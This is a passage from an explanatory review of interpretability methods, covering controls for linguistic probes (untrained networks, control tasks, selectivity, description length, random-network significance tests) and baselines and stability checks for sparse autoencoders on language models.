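| 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 | 62.3 | 60.9 | 83.9 |

When the probe was trained on all the sentences, the trained network beat the untrained one by 3 points on parts of speech. When the probe was trained on only 1% of them, the gap was 20 points, and the untrained network did worse than the lookup table.

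Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe on the untrained network was memorising combinations of neighbouring words along with their tags, which takes many examples. To test this, they trained probes to name a nearby word from the activations at a given position. These probes did better on the untrained networks than on any trained one. The probe on the trained network did better at tagging even though the identities of neighbouring words were harder to read from that network's activations, so it must have used something other than those identities.

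Most of that advantage came from what the network learned about individual words rather than from processing context. A probe trained on 1% of the sentences, using only the trained network's embeddings, got 89.7% of the tags right, which accounts for about 15 of the 20 points. Trained embeddings probably place similar words close together, so a probe can guess the tag of a word that was not in its training sentences.

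### Random labels for words

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured the probe's contribution by giving it a task that the model could not have learned. They worked with ELMo, a language model from 2018, and built the *control task* for parts of speech as follows:

1. List every distinct word in the text.
2. For each word, draw one of the 45 tags at random, with common tags more likely than rare ones.
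3. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever the sentence.

*Selectivity* is then

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) uses the same kind of control. It gives the example of a probe that learns to label the embedding of "walk" as a verb every time, without using the word's role in the sentence. In a control task, "walk" might be tagged as a preposition everywhere. A probe that can learn thousands of such pairings could have learned the real tags in the same way.

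Every occurrence of a word has to have the same random label. If each occurrence had its own, no probe could beat chance on new sentences, and selectivity would just be accuracy on the real task minus chance. With one label per word, a probe that memorises perfectly gets every word it saw in training right and has to guess only for new ones.

On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe tagged 97.2% of words correctly and scored 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0. An MLP probe with 1,000 hidden units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The MLP's 0.1-point advantage on real tags is therefore poor evidence that ELMo contains information a linear probe can't extract.

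Cutting the MLP to 10 hidden units raised its selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was the most common way to constrain a probe, did not improve selectivity.

The two probes also made different mistakes. The MLP was better at telling adjectives from nouns, but it often labelled proper names ending in "s", such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the MLP combined two separate clues, that the word looks plural and that it is a name. If they are right, an MLP probe can make distinctions that the model itself doesn't make.

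Selectivity is hard to compare across tasks because some control tasks are easier than others. Hewitt and Liang also trained probes to find the word on which each word depends grammatically. The control task linked each word to itself, to the first word in the sentence or to the last, so the probe had to memorise one of only three rules per word, rather than one of 45 tags as in the part-of-speech control. An MLP probe scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, for a selectivity of −0.7. This is lower than the 4.5 for parts of speech partly because the control was easier.

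### Which layer represents parts of speech?

Several earlier studies had found that probes tag parts of speech slightly better from ELMo's first layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang repeated the comparison using selectivity and included an untrained network that processed ELMo's trained word embeddings with random weights. The results for the linear probe follow.

| Activations | Real tags | Control task | Selectivity |
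|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Accuracy on real tags was 0.6 points higher for the first layer, but selectivity was 5.4 points higher for the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's higher accuracy may come from word identity, which is easier to read there because the layer is closer to the embeddings. The MLP probe showed the same pattern. But on grammatical dependencies, the simplest probe was slightly more selective on the first layer (6.7 against 6.2), so the second layer is not more selective for every task and probe.

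The comparison with the untrained network is more informative. Probes for part of speech are only slightly more accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on a network with random weights (96.3%). But word identity is much harder to read from ELMo's second layer, so the probe there must rely more on other information. A researcher who looked only at accuracy might miss this and conclude that ELMo had learned nothing about parts of speech beyond its embeddings.

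A layer can also become more selective by losing information about word identity, without gaining any about grammar. The second layer's higher selectivity suggests that the probe's accuracy depends less on memorised words, but it is not evidence that the layer contains more information about parts of speech than the first.

Barez and colleagues go further and treat high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property. That may be true, but it doesn't show that the layers learned anything, since layers with random weights reached a selectivity of 20.6. A probe study that reports selectivity therefore still needs an untrained network as a control.

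### Should a probe be simple?

Hewitt and Liang's results seem to favour simple probes. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue for the opposite policy, which is to use the most accurate probe available. They define the goal of probing as estimating the information that the activations R contain about the tags T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

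H(T) is the uncertainty about a tag before seeing the activations, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Nobody can calculate H(T | R) directly, but a probe's average loss on new data, measured in bits, can't be lower than H(T | R) in the long run. Weak and strong probes therefore estimate the same quantity, but a stronger probe's loss is closer to the true value.

They also object to the design of control tasks. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label. The best strategy is therefore to memorise each word's label and guess the most common label for new words, which makes the task quite unlike language.

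The argument is correct about how much information the activations contain. But the amount of information can't be used to distinguish a trained network from a random one that preserves its input. A network computes its activations from the sentence, so they can't contain more information about the tags than the sentence does. If they preserve the whole sentence, they contain exactly as much, whatever the weights are. Hewitt and Liang similarly note that a flexible enough probe, given enough data, could learn any task from activations that preserve the whole sentence.

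Researchers who ask what a model has learned usually want to know how easily the rest of the model could use a property. The probe's complexity then matters, because a later layer can only do a limited amount of computation. Pimentel and colleagues instead ask how much information the activations contain about the property. As a baseline, they subtract the information available from a simpler function of the activations, such as one that keeps only the word's identity.

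Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure both how well a probe does and how much effort it needs. They imagine a sender who has to transmit the labels to a receiver who already has the activations. In one version of the method:

1. The sender transmits the first block of labels without compression.
2. Both sides train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
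3. The sender uses the probe's predictions to compress the next block, at a cost of −log₂ p bits for each label, where p is the probability that the probe gave to the right label.
4. They retrain the probe and continue to the end.

Suppose there are 1,000 labels, each with two possible values, so they take 1,000 bits uncompressed. With one set of activations, the first 100 labels take one bit each, and after that the probe gives the right answer a probability of 0.9. The total is 100 + 900 × 0.152, or about 237 bits. With another set, the first 100 labels also take one bit each, but the probability is then 0.6 until the probe has been trained on 500 labels, and 0.9 after that. The total is 100 + 400 × 0.737 + 500 × 0.152, or about 471 bits. Both probes end up equally accurate, but the property is easier to learn from the first set of activations.

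Description length thus captures in one number much of what Zhang and Bowman found by varying the amount of training data. Voita and Titov tested it with Hewitt and Liang's data and one of their least selective probes, and report that it doesn't require the careful tuning that selectivity does. But researchers still have to calculate the description length for a random network for comparison.

Another objection is that control accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe. To give "walk" its arbitrary label, a probe first has to recognise "walk" in the activations, and some activations make this easier than others. This mattered in *Probing via Prompting* (2022), which replaces the separate classifier with a trained prompt that gets the language model itself to produce the labels. This method scored about 94% on real parts of speech and 74.5% on random ones, which made it the least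 selective probe in the comparison. Low selectivity suggests that a probe is learning the task itself, but the paper's other tests indicated that this one learned less by itself than ordinary probes did.

The results for untrained networks in Hewitt and Liang's own table support this objection. The same linear probe scored between 65% and 76% on the control task depending only on which activations it received. Selectivity therefore depends on both the probe and the activations, so researchers can't use it to rank probes without accounting for the activations.

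### Control labels for other shortcuts

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) considers position as another possible shortcut for probes, besides word identity. Its probes predict whether a hidden state from a chain of written reasoning will lead the model to the right answer when copied into another run. States from early in the chain succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could do fairly well just by detecting how early a state is.

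The study uses two sets of control labels. The first gives all the states at a position the same random label, so a probe can succeed only by recognising the position. The second shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which preserves each position's success rate but removes any connection between a particular state and its result.

Selectivity here is the area under the ROC curve with the real labels minus the area with the shuffled labels. It was positive for all 50 probes in the main analysis and averaged 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone can't explain the probes' success. The control does not test for other shortcuts, such as the difficulty of the question.

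A probe for deception would need the same kinds of controls. If every deceptive example in the training data begins with an instruction to lie, the probe may detect only the instruction. A probe on an untrained network could then do well too, because the words of the instruction affect that network's activations. A researcher could also give each type of instruction an arbitrary label and test whether a probe learns those labels just as easily.

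### Properties that the model does not need

A probe can pass these tests and still detect something that the model never uses. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using data where a property such as the verb's tense did not help with the task. Probes could still read the property from the activations, largely because the word embeddings already contained it.

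The probes correctly detected the property, but neither a weaker probe nor a better estimate of information would have shown that the task didn't require it. To find out whether a model uses a property, researchers have to intervene, for example by removing the property from the activations.

### Testing against many random networks

Conneau and colleagues reported one score for each untrained encoder, which doesn't show how much the score varies from one set of random weights to another. An appendix to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison into a significance test. A researcher trains the same kind of probe on the real model and on B networks with different random weights, then calculates

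p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the real model) / (B + 1)

With B random networks, the p-value cannot be smaller than 1/(B + 1). The first version of the paper, from December 2025, used 20, which gives a minimum of 1/21, or about 0.048. A later version used 100, for a minimum of about 0.0099.

Either number is enough for a single test at the 5% level, but most probe studies test every layer. For a model with 12 layers, the Bonferroni correction requires p ≤ 0.05/12, or about 0.0042. The smallest possible p-value, 1/(B + 1), is that low only with at least 239 random networks. With 100, a layer that beat all of them would still have a corrected p-value of about 0.12.

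Other solutions need fewer random networks. Under the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at 5%, the result would be significant if at least three of the 12 layers beat all 100 random networks. A researcher could also compare the real model's best score across all layers with each random network's best score. This gives each random network as many chances at a high score as the real model, and 19 random networks are enough for a test at the 5% level. The method works less well if scores differ widely between layers for reasons unrelated to training, because every layer of the real model then has to beat the scores from the layer where random networks do best.

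The appendix reports three experiments, each with 100 random networks in the later version.

The sentiment probes classified film reviews as positive or negative from BERT's average activations on 1,000 sentences. Probes on every layer of the trained model beat random guessing by a wide margin, but on no layer did they do significantly better than probes on the random networks. For a single layer to miss the 5% significance level, at least five of the 100 random networks must have scored as high as the trained one.

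The experiment shows that a probe's success on this task, compared only with guessing, is very weak evidence about what BERT learned. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. The random networks received the words of each review, so their probes probably detected some real information about sentiment too. The trained model's advantage also tended to grow in later layers, and 1,000 sentences may be too few to detect a modest difference.

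In part-of-speech tagging with 500 sentences of news text, only BERT's middle layers did significantly better than the random networks, and they beat those networks by much less than they beat the baseline of always guessing the most common tag. The later version of the paper warns against concluding that the other layers lack part-of-speech information, since much of it is already available in the token embeddings.

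The result for the outer layers is surprising given what Zhang and Bowman found. Their smallest training set had about 400 sentences, and their trained network scored 20 points higher than the untrained one. The networks, probes and texts were different, so the results don't contradict each other. But the gap is large enough that somebody should repeat the BERT experiment before relying on it.

*Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) trained linear probes to predict a place's latitude and longitude from a language model's activations on its name. Many readers took the probes' success as a sign that language models contain something like a map of the world. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats one of these experiments on the 12-layer model Pythia-160m. It scores the probes by R², the share of the variation in coordinates that a probe predicts. An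 R² of 0 is no better than always guessing the average location, and 1 is perfect.

The raw embeddings gave an R² of about 0.45. Names contain geographical clues, because words such as "San" and "Saint" are more common in some regions than in others. Passing the embeddings through random layers lowered the R² to about 0.38 at the last layer. The trained layers did better than the random ones, slightly at first and more clearly towards the end. At the last layer, the trained model was about 25 standard deviations above the average random network, a difference that would remain significant after any reasonable correction for testing 12 layers.

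The claim that the model learned something about geography therefore holds up, but the result shows much less learning than a comparison with 0 would suggest. Even the random last layer is fairly easy to beat, because the random layers damaged information that was present in the embeddings. A network that copied its embeddings unchanged to the last layer would beat the random networks there without having computed anything about places. A stricter test would compare the last layer with the raw embeddings, which scored 0.45.

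## Random baselines for sparse autoencoders

A probe can only find a property that somebody has already labelled. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) don't need labels, which is their main attraction, but this also leaves researchers without correct answers to check them against. Researchers instead judge an SAE by indirect measures, such as how accurately it reconstructs the activations and how well a language model can describe its latents. To find out how meaningful a good score is, they can compare it with the score of an SAE trained on an untrained network, or of an SAE with some of its parameters frozen during training.

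### How researchers train and score an SAE

An SAE has two parts. The *encoder* turns a list of activations x into a list z with one number per latent, and the *decoder* uses z to build an approximation x̂ of the original:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The W's are tables of weights, the b's are lists of constants, and f sets most of the latents to zero. Each column of W_dec is one latent's direction. In the basic *ReLU* version, training minimises

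|x − x̂|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

where the first term penalises errors and the second penalises active latents. *TopK* SAEs drop the second term and keep only the k largest latent activations for each token. *BatchTopK* SAEs keep the largest across a whole batch of tokens, *JumpReLU* SAEs learn a separate threshold for each latent, and *Matryoshka* SAEs arrange the dictionary in nested groups.

The usual measure of accuracy is the *explained variance*,

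1 − (average of |x − x̂|²) / (average of |x − x̄|²)

where x̄ is the average activation. Like the R² of a probe, it is 0 for always guessing the average and 1 for a perfect reconstruction.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, calculated auto-interpretability scores as follows:

1. For each latent, they collected up to 15 of the text sequences that activate it most.
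2. GPT-4o-mini read these and wrote a short description, such as "math expressions".
3. A second copy of GPT-4o-mini saw the description and 100 sequences. Half of them activated the latent, at varying strengths, and half were random sequences that did not.
4. The score was the share of sequences that the second copy sorted correctly, so guessing would score 0.5.

A high score shows that the description fits, but not that the network learned the concept. For example, a latent active on every occurrence of "Tuesday" would score almost perfectly, but a random network could easily produce such a latent because "Tuesday" has the same embedding each time.

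### SAEs trained on random networks

In 2023 Bricken and colleagues compared auto-interpretability scores for a trained and a random transformer with a single layer, and the scores separated the two well. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, by Heap and colleagues, repeated the comparison on the Pythia family of language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. It used three kinds of random network and a control:

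- *New weights throughout.* Heap and colleagues replaced every table of weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance.
- *New weights, old embeddings.* They did the same but kept the trained embeddings.
- *Step 0.* They used the weights that the Pythia models had before training.
- *Noise control.* They kept the trained network but gave each token a fresh random embedding every time it appeared, so that "Tuesday" looked different on each occurrence.

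The noise control checks the scoring procedure. Its latents have no consistent connection to the text, so no description should predict where they activate.

Heap and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on layers of each network and scored 100 random latents from each SAE. In their main measure, *fuzzing*, a language model judges whether the tokens marked in a text fit the latent's description. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the noise control stayed close to chance. In the smallest models, the random networks scored lower, consistent with Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding for a one-layer model. The title therefore slightly overstates the result, but the scores were least useful on the largest models, where researchers need them most.

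Reconstruction measures were also broadly similar for trained and random networks. The networks with new weights resembled the trained one more closely than the step-0 network did. Heap and colleagues suggest this is because training changes the overall size of the weights, and the new weights kept the trained size. A researcher who used only the step-0 network as a baseline could mistake a difference in weight size for evidence of learning.

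Averages over 100 latents could hide a minority of latents that only a trained network would produce. Heap and colleagues had expected the trained networks to have more abstract latents, so they also measured how far each latent depended on particular tokens. If pₜ is the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token t, its token entropy is

H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

Entropy is 0 for a latent that responds to a single token and 3 for one that responds equally to eight tokens. In trained networks, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In random networks, it was usually lower and did not rise in this way.

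Entropy can't replace the auto-interpretability score, because the noise control had high entropy in every layer. A latent for legal language and a latent that responds to nothing in particular are both active on many different tokens. The trained networks differed in having both high entropy and accurate descriptions. Heap and colleagues call the entropy measure preliminary, and they don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones.

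### Why a random network has readable latents

Heap and colleagues offer two explanations, both involving *superposition*, in which a layer represents more features than it has units. Each feature has its own direction, and only a few features are active at a time.

According to the first explanation, the text already has this structure and a random network preserves it. Suppose the input is x = Ds, where s is a long list of features, nearly all zero, and each column of D is a feature's direction. Multiplying x by any table of weights W gives

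Wx = (WD)s

The same few features are active as before, but their directions are new, and an SAE could still look for them. A real network also has steps other than plain multiplications, so the equation makes the explanation plausible but does not prove it.

The second explanation is that random networks create sparse structure of their own. Heap and colleagues passed artificial data built from sparse features, and also Gaussian noise, through a small random MLP. Before the MLP, SAEs could represent the sparse-feature data with much sparser latents than the noise, but afterwards the gap was far smaller. The MLP also seemed to make a set of word embeddings sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open which explanation matters more in transformers.

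If the structure of the text is responsible, random networks should do worse on data without it. Heap and colleagues cite a 2024 study of chess models by Karvonen and colleagues, in which SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. In language, a rare word such as "serendipitous" is sparse, meaningful and already present in the input. In chess, a knight fork, where one knight attacks two pieces at once, is a useful concept, but it need not be rare, and it depends on the relative positions of several pieces. A random network should therefore be a harder baseline to beat for latents that follow particular words than for latents that a network has to compute from many parts of its input.

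### Recovering features known in advance

As a positive control, Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, each a random direction in a 100-dimensional space. Each activation was a sum of about 20 features in varying amounts. They then trained four types of SAE, giving each the correct dictionary size and number of active latents. They counted a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with some latent's direction was above 0.8.

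In the first version, every feature was equally common. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the 3,200 features, with BatchTopK finding only 3. TopK recovered 99.9% of them, so the features could be recovered, and the other SAEs had built their reconstructions from different directions.

In the second version, some features were thousands of times more common than others, as seems to be true in language models. All four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7 to 9%, missing nearly all but the most common ones.

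This second result is less surprising given how unevenly the features were distributed. Under the distribution that Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all feature activations, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%. Because the rare features contribute little, an SAE can explain most of the variance without recovering most of the dictionary. Missing rare features is still a serious problem for anyone hoping to use SAEs to find rare concepts, such as deception. But the first version is better evidence that good reconstruction doesn't imply the right features, because all its features were equally common.

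The artificial features were also independent of one another, unlike those in real text. Korznikov and colleagues repeated the test on SynthSAEBench, a benchmark with correlated features, and TopK's features again came closest to the true ones. They found no similar advantage for TopK on a real language model, so its success on artificial data is not a good reason to trust it elsewhere.

### Freezing parts of the SAE

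For their main experiment, Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomised part of the SAE. This tests a different claim from the one Heap and colleagues tested. A random network shows whether a score depends on what the language model learned, while a partly random SAE shows whether it depends on what the SAE learned. There were three baselines:

- *Frozen decoder.* The latents' directions are random and never change. Only the encoder and the constants learn.
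- *Frozen encoder.* The encoder's weights are random, so the pattern that triggers each latent is largely fixed in advance. Activation thresholds and directions can still be learned.
- *Soft-frozen decoder.* Each direction starts at random and can move, but its cosine similarity with its starting point must stay at 0.8 or above.

They trained SAEs on one layer of Llama-3-8B and two layers of Gemma-2-2B, using 500 million tokens per SAE. Besides explained variance and auto-interpretability, they used two tests of how useful the latents are. *Sparse probing* picks the latent that best separates texts with and without a concept, such as positive sentiment, and measures how accurately it classifies them. *Causal editing* changes latents to alter one fact in the model's output, such as the country Paris is in, while preserving others, such as the language Parisians speak. Its score averages how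 well the edit changes the intended fact and how well it preserves the others.

The paper's abstract reports that the baselines "match fully-trained SAEs" in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72). The 0.69 comes from the frozen-decoder baseline and the 0.73 from the soft-frozen one. The table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 160 latents active at a time.

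| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder, cosine at least 0.80 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Soft-frozen decoder, cosine at least 0.90 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| Soft-frozen decoder, cosine at least 0.95 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| Frozen decoder, random directions matched to the activations | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
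| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

For the second kind of frozen decoder, Korznikov and colleagues drew directions with the same overall spread as real activations. SAEs with these decoders still explained far less variance than fully trained SAEs, and the gap was similar for JumpReLU (0.58 against 0.85). They were also much worse at editing. In single runs with 160 or more active latents, BatchTopK SAEs scored 0.57 to 0.62 on editing with frozen decoders and 0.72 to 0.74 when fully trained.

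Interpretability scores follow the same pattern. In a single run of 200 latents each, the soft-frozen BatchTopK SAE averaged 0.88 and the fully trained one averaged 0.90. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of the latents scored above 0.7.

### How random is a soft-frozen decoder?

The headline thus depends heavily on the soft-frozen decoder. Korznikov and colleagues argue that its directions are close to random because the chance that any of them could come within the permitted distance of a given feature is less than 1 in 10³¹⁵. This is correct, but it only rules out a cosine similarity of 0.8 or more between a latent and the feature. A direction can learn a good deal without getting that close:

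1. Let r be a latent's random starting direction and f the direction of a real feature, both of length 1. In 2,304 dimensions, the size of this layer, r and f are almost certainly nearly at right angles.
2. The latent may move to 0.8r + 0.6f. This has length √(0.64 + 0.36) = 1, and its cosine similarity with r is 0.8, so the rule allows it.
3. Its cosine similarity with f is now 0.6.

By comparison, the cosine similarities between random directions in this space and f have mean 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√2,304, or about 0.02. The best of the SAE's 73,728 random directions would reach only about 0.09. A soft-frozen latent can therefore align far more closely with a real feature than any random latent would. It could reach 0.31 even with the cosine limit at 0.95.

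The scores suggest that this freedom matters. Explained variance was 0.43 with a fully frozen decoder and 0.69 with one that must stay within a cosine of 0.95, while the editing score rose from 0.56 to 0.68. The soft-frozen results show that an SAE can do well with directions that are only partly right. However, the soft-frozen decoder is not a null model, because it still has the property under test.

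Korznikov and colleagues chose this baseline because ordinary SAEs seem to behave like it early in training. After 5% of training, a JumpReLU SAE had reached an explained variance of 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, and most of its directions had barely moved. But they measured this movement only up to 10% of training, when many directions' similarity to their starting values had fallen to around 0.8, so the directions may have moved much further by the end.

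An edit that changed nothing would average 0.5 on the editing test, scoring 0 for changing the intended fact and 1 for leaving the others alone. The fully trained SAE in the table beats this do-nothing score by 0.22, the frozen encoder by 0.14 and the frozen decoders by about 0.06. On the other two layers that Korznikov and colleagues tested, fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so they had almost no editing success for a random baseline to match. One frozen decoder on Llama-3-8B failed completely, with an explained variance of 0 and probing accuracy at chance, and still scored 0.485 on editing.

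The sparse probing results support the paper's argument better. When the probe could use one latent, an SAE with a fully frozen decoder scored 0.69 and a fully trained SAE scored 0.72, where guessing would score 0.5. With five latents, the gap widened slightly, to 0.80 against 0.85. Korznikov and colleagues attribute the frozen decoder's performance to chance matches in such a large dictionary. But its latents are not pure noise, because the SAE's encoder still learns and the underlying network is trained, as it was for the random directions in BERT.

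An appendix compares fully trained and frozen SAEs across all layers, with three random seeds for each. The fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing, and 20 of 30 on editing. Three seeds are too few to detect modest differences reliably, so the remaining comparisons don't show that the two kinds of SAE were equally good.

Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing how researchers evaluate SAEs, not judging SAEs themselves. They recommend training all three baselines alongside any new type of SAE and comparing their scores on each measure separately. This is good advice, and applying it to their own results gives a mixed picture. The measures do detect learning, but a high score on interpretability or single-latent probing is little evidence that the SAE found the right directions.

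### Simpler methods for the same job

An SAE that beats every random baseline could still be the wrong tool if a simpler method does the job better. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with a range of other methods on two tasks: detecting whether a text contains a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and *steering*, which means making a model bring the concept into its answers.

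The experiment used 500 concepts for each of four layers across two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The concepts came from existing descriptions of an SAE's latents, so the SAE had a latent for each one. For the other methods, a language model wrote a training set of 144 examples per concept, half with the concept and half without.

One of the simplest alternatives is the *difference in means*. It subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it:

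w = mean(h, concept present) − mean(h, concept absent)

To detect the concept in a new text, the researcher calculates w · h for each token and takes the highest value. To steer the model, the researcher adds a multiple of w to its activations as it generates text.

A language model rated each steered answer from 0 to 2 on three questions: whether it included the concept, whether it followed the instruction and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single 0 makes the whole score 0. This matters because a steered model may write "bridge bridge bridge", which includes the concept but isn't fluent and doesn't follow the instruction.

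Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best for steering, and finetuning came second. For detection, methods such as the difference in means did best. SAEs were not competitive on either task.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replied with what they call a partial rebuttal. They suspected that the descriptions were at fault, since a language model had written them from examples and nobody had checked them against labelled data. They used posts from the Stack Exchange forums, which users tag with topics such as "baseball":

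1. For each latent and each tag, they measured how well the latent's activity predicted the tag. Their measure, a version of the F1 score, requires both high precision and high recall.
2. They dropped rare tags, as well as latents that seemed unlikely to affect the model's output.
3. They kept the 50 best pairs of latent and tag, and steered the model by fixing the latent's activation at a chosen strength.

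With these latents, SAEs came close to the score that Wu and colleagues had reported for LoRA, a form of finetuning that takes relatively little compute, but still did worse than prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen argue that prompting is a somewhat unfair baseline because the models were trained to follow instructions. That would matter in judging how well SAEs describe the model, but someone who only wants an answer about baseball has no reason to discount prompting, the easiest method.

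The reply shows that some SAE latents steer well and that poor labels had hidden this, but not that SAEs match LoRA in general. Jørgensen and Hansen selected their latents partly for their likely effect on the output, whereas Wu and colleagues had sampled concepts from a list, so the two scores cover different concepts. The new method also needs labelled data, which removes part of the appeal of SAEs. Researchers who have labelled data could also use the difference in means.

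SAEs have also done poorly in other comparisons. Korznikov and colleagues cite Kantamneni and colleagues' case study of probing, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), among work that found SAEs generalise poorly. They also cite a March 2025 update from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, whose title mentions negative results on practical tasks and a decision to give SAE research lower priority. In the CHIVE experiments described earlier, SAE descriptions didn't help a predictor that had already read the transcript. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026), Orgad, Barez and colleagues want such comparisons to become routine and list beating prompting and finetuning as one mark of a successful method.

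These comparisons don't test the use of SAEs to find candidate concepts that nobody thought to label, the task for which SAEs have the fewest alternatives. With prompts, probes and the difference in means, the researcher has to name the concept first.

### Training the same SAE twice

When SAEs are used to discover features, it matters whether a second SAE would find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights. Because an SAE's latents come in no particular order, Paulo and Belrose matched the latents of the two SAEs one-to-one, choosing the pairing with the highest average similarity. They did this once with the encoder weights and once with the decoder weights. A latent counted as *shared* if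 both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

SAEs trained with different random seeds shared 42% of their latents on Pythia-160M, with about 33,000 latents per SAE, and 30% on Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000. Adding more seeds only slowly increased the share of latents found in at least one other SAE. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight.

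These figures are far above chance, since two random directions in so large a space would almost never have a cosine similarity of 0.7. But they are too low to treat one SAE's dictionary as the list of features the model uses. Unshared latents could also look convincing, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. It had an auto-interpretability score of 0.865, but its nearest partner in the other SAE responded to something else. Shared latents scored higher on average, but a good score for a single latent doesn't show that it would reappear in another SAE.

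The overlap was lower with larger dictionaries and higher with longer training. ReLU SAEs were more stable than TopK SAEs, but TopK did best at recovering artificial features. Earlier work on smaller ReLU SAEs for GPT-2 had found that more than 90% of latents were shared.

A shared seed can also inflate the overlap between SAEs. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in its Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. If directions stay near their starting points for much of training, as Korznikov and colleagues suggest, two of these SAEs may have matching latents partly because they started with the same directions.

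### Are the missing latents lost?

An unshared latent might be noise or one of several equally good ways to describe something real. To investigate, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a latent with a similar direction. On average, about 75% did. This is higher than in the earlier study, but these SAEs were smaller and the test required a match only in the decoder. Most latents reappeared nearly every time, a smaller group almost never did, and few fell in between.

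Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing stable latents from the SAE's reconstruction damaged the model's predictions far more than removing unstable ones, although they removed four unstable latents for every stable one. They chose this ratio because unstable latents are active less often (on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones).

Stable and unstable latents also differed in what they responded to. Automatic descriptions mentioned substrings, or parts of words, for 39% of unstable latents and 11% of stable ones. The word "phrase" appeared in the descriptions of 4% of unstable latents and 32% of stable ones. GPT-5 could tell from the description alone which group a latent belonged to with 88% accuracy. Auto-interpretability therefore does carry some information about stability, but more in the content of the descriptions than in their scores.

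The unstable latents differed from one SAE to the next, but each SAE's set covered much the same part of the activation space. If some of the model's activity varies within a region of several dimensions and no direction in it stands out, many sets of axes describe the region equally well, and SAEs trained from different seeds end up with different ones. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with artificial data, where SAEs recovered the right region but not the individual features inside it.

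If this is the main cause, researchers can make claims about a region even when its individual latents are arbitrary. Naming one unstable latent and treating it as a unit of the model's computation would still be a mistake, because the latent is not identifiable.

### More data

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, asked how much data an SAE needs before its latents stabilize. They compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million, using Paulo and Belrose's strict definition of a shared latent. The table gives the share of latents in Gemma-2-2B SAEs that matched the reference.

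| Training tokens | BatchTopK | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

Even when trained on only 5 million tokens, the SAEs reconstructed activations nearly as well as the reference SAE. The BatchTopK SAE shared only 2% of its latents with the reference. Like the results on artificial data, this shows that good reconstruction is weak evidence that an SAE has found particular features. Auto-interpretability scores did not rise steadily with more data, and in some settings they fell.

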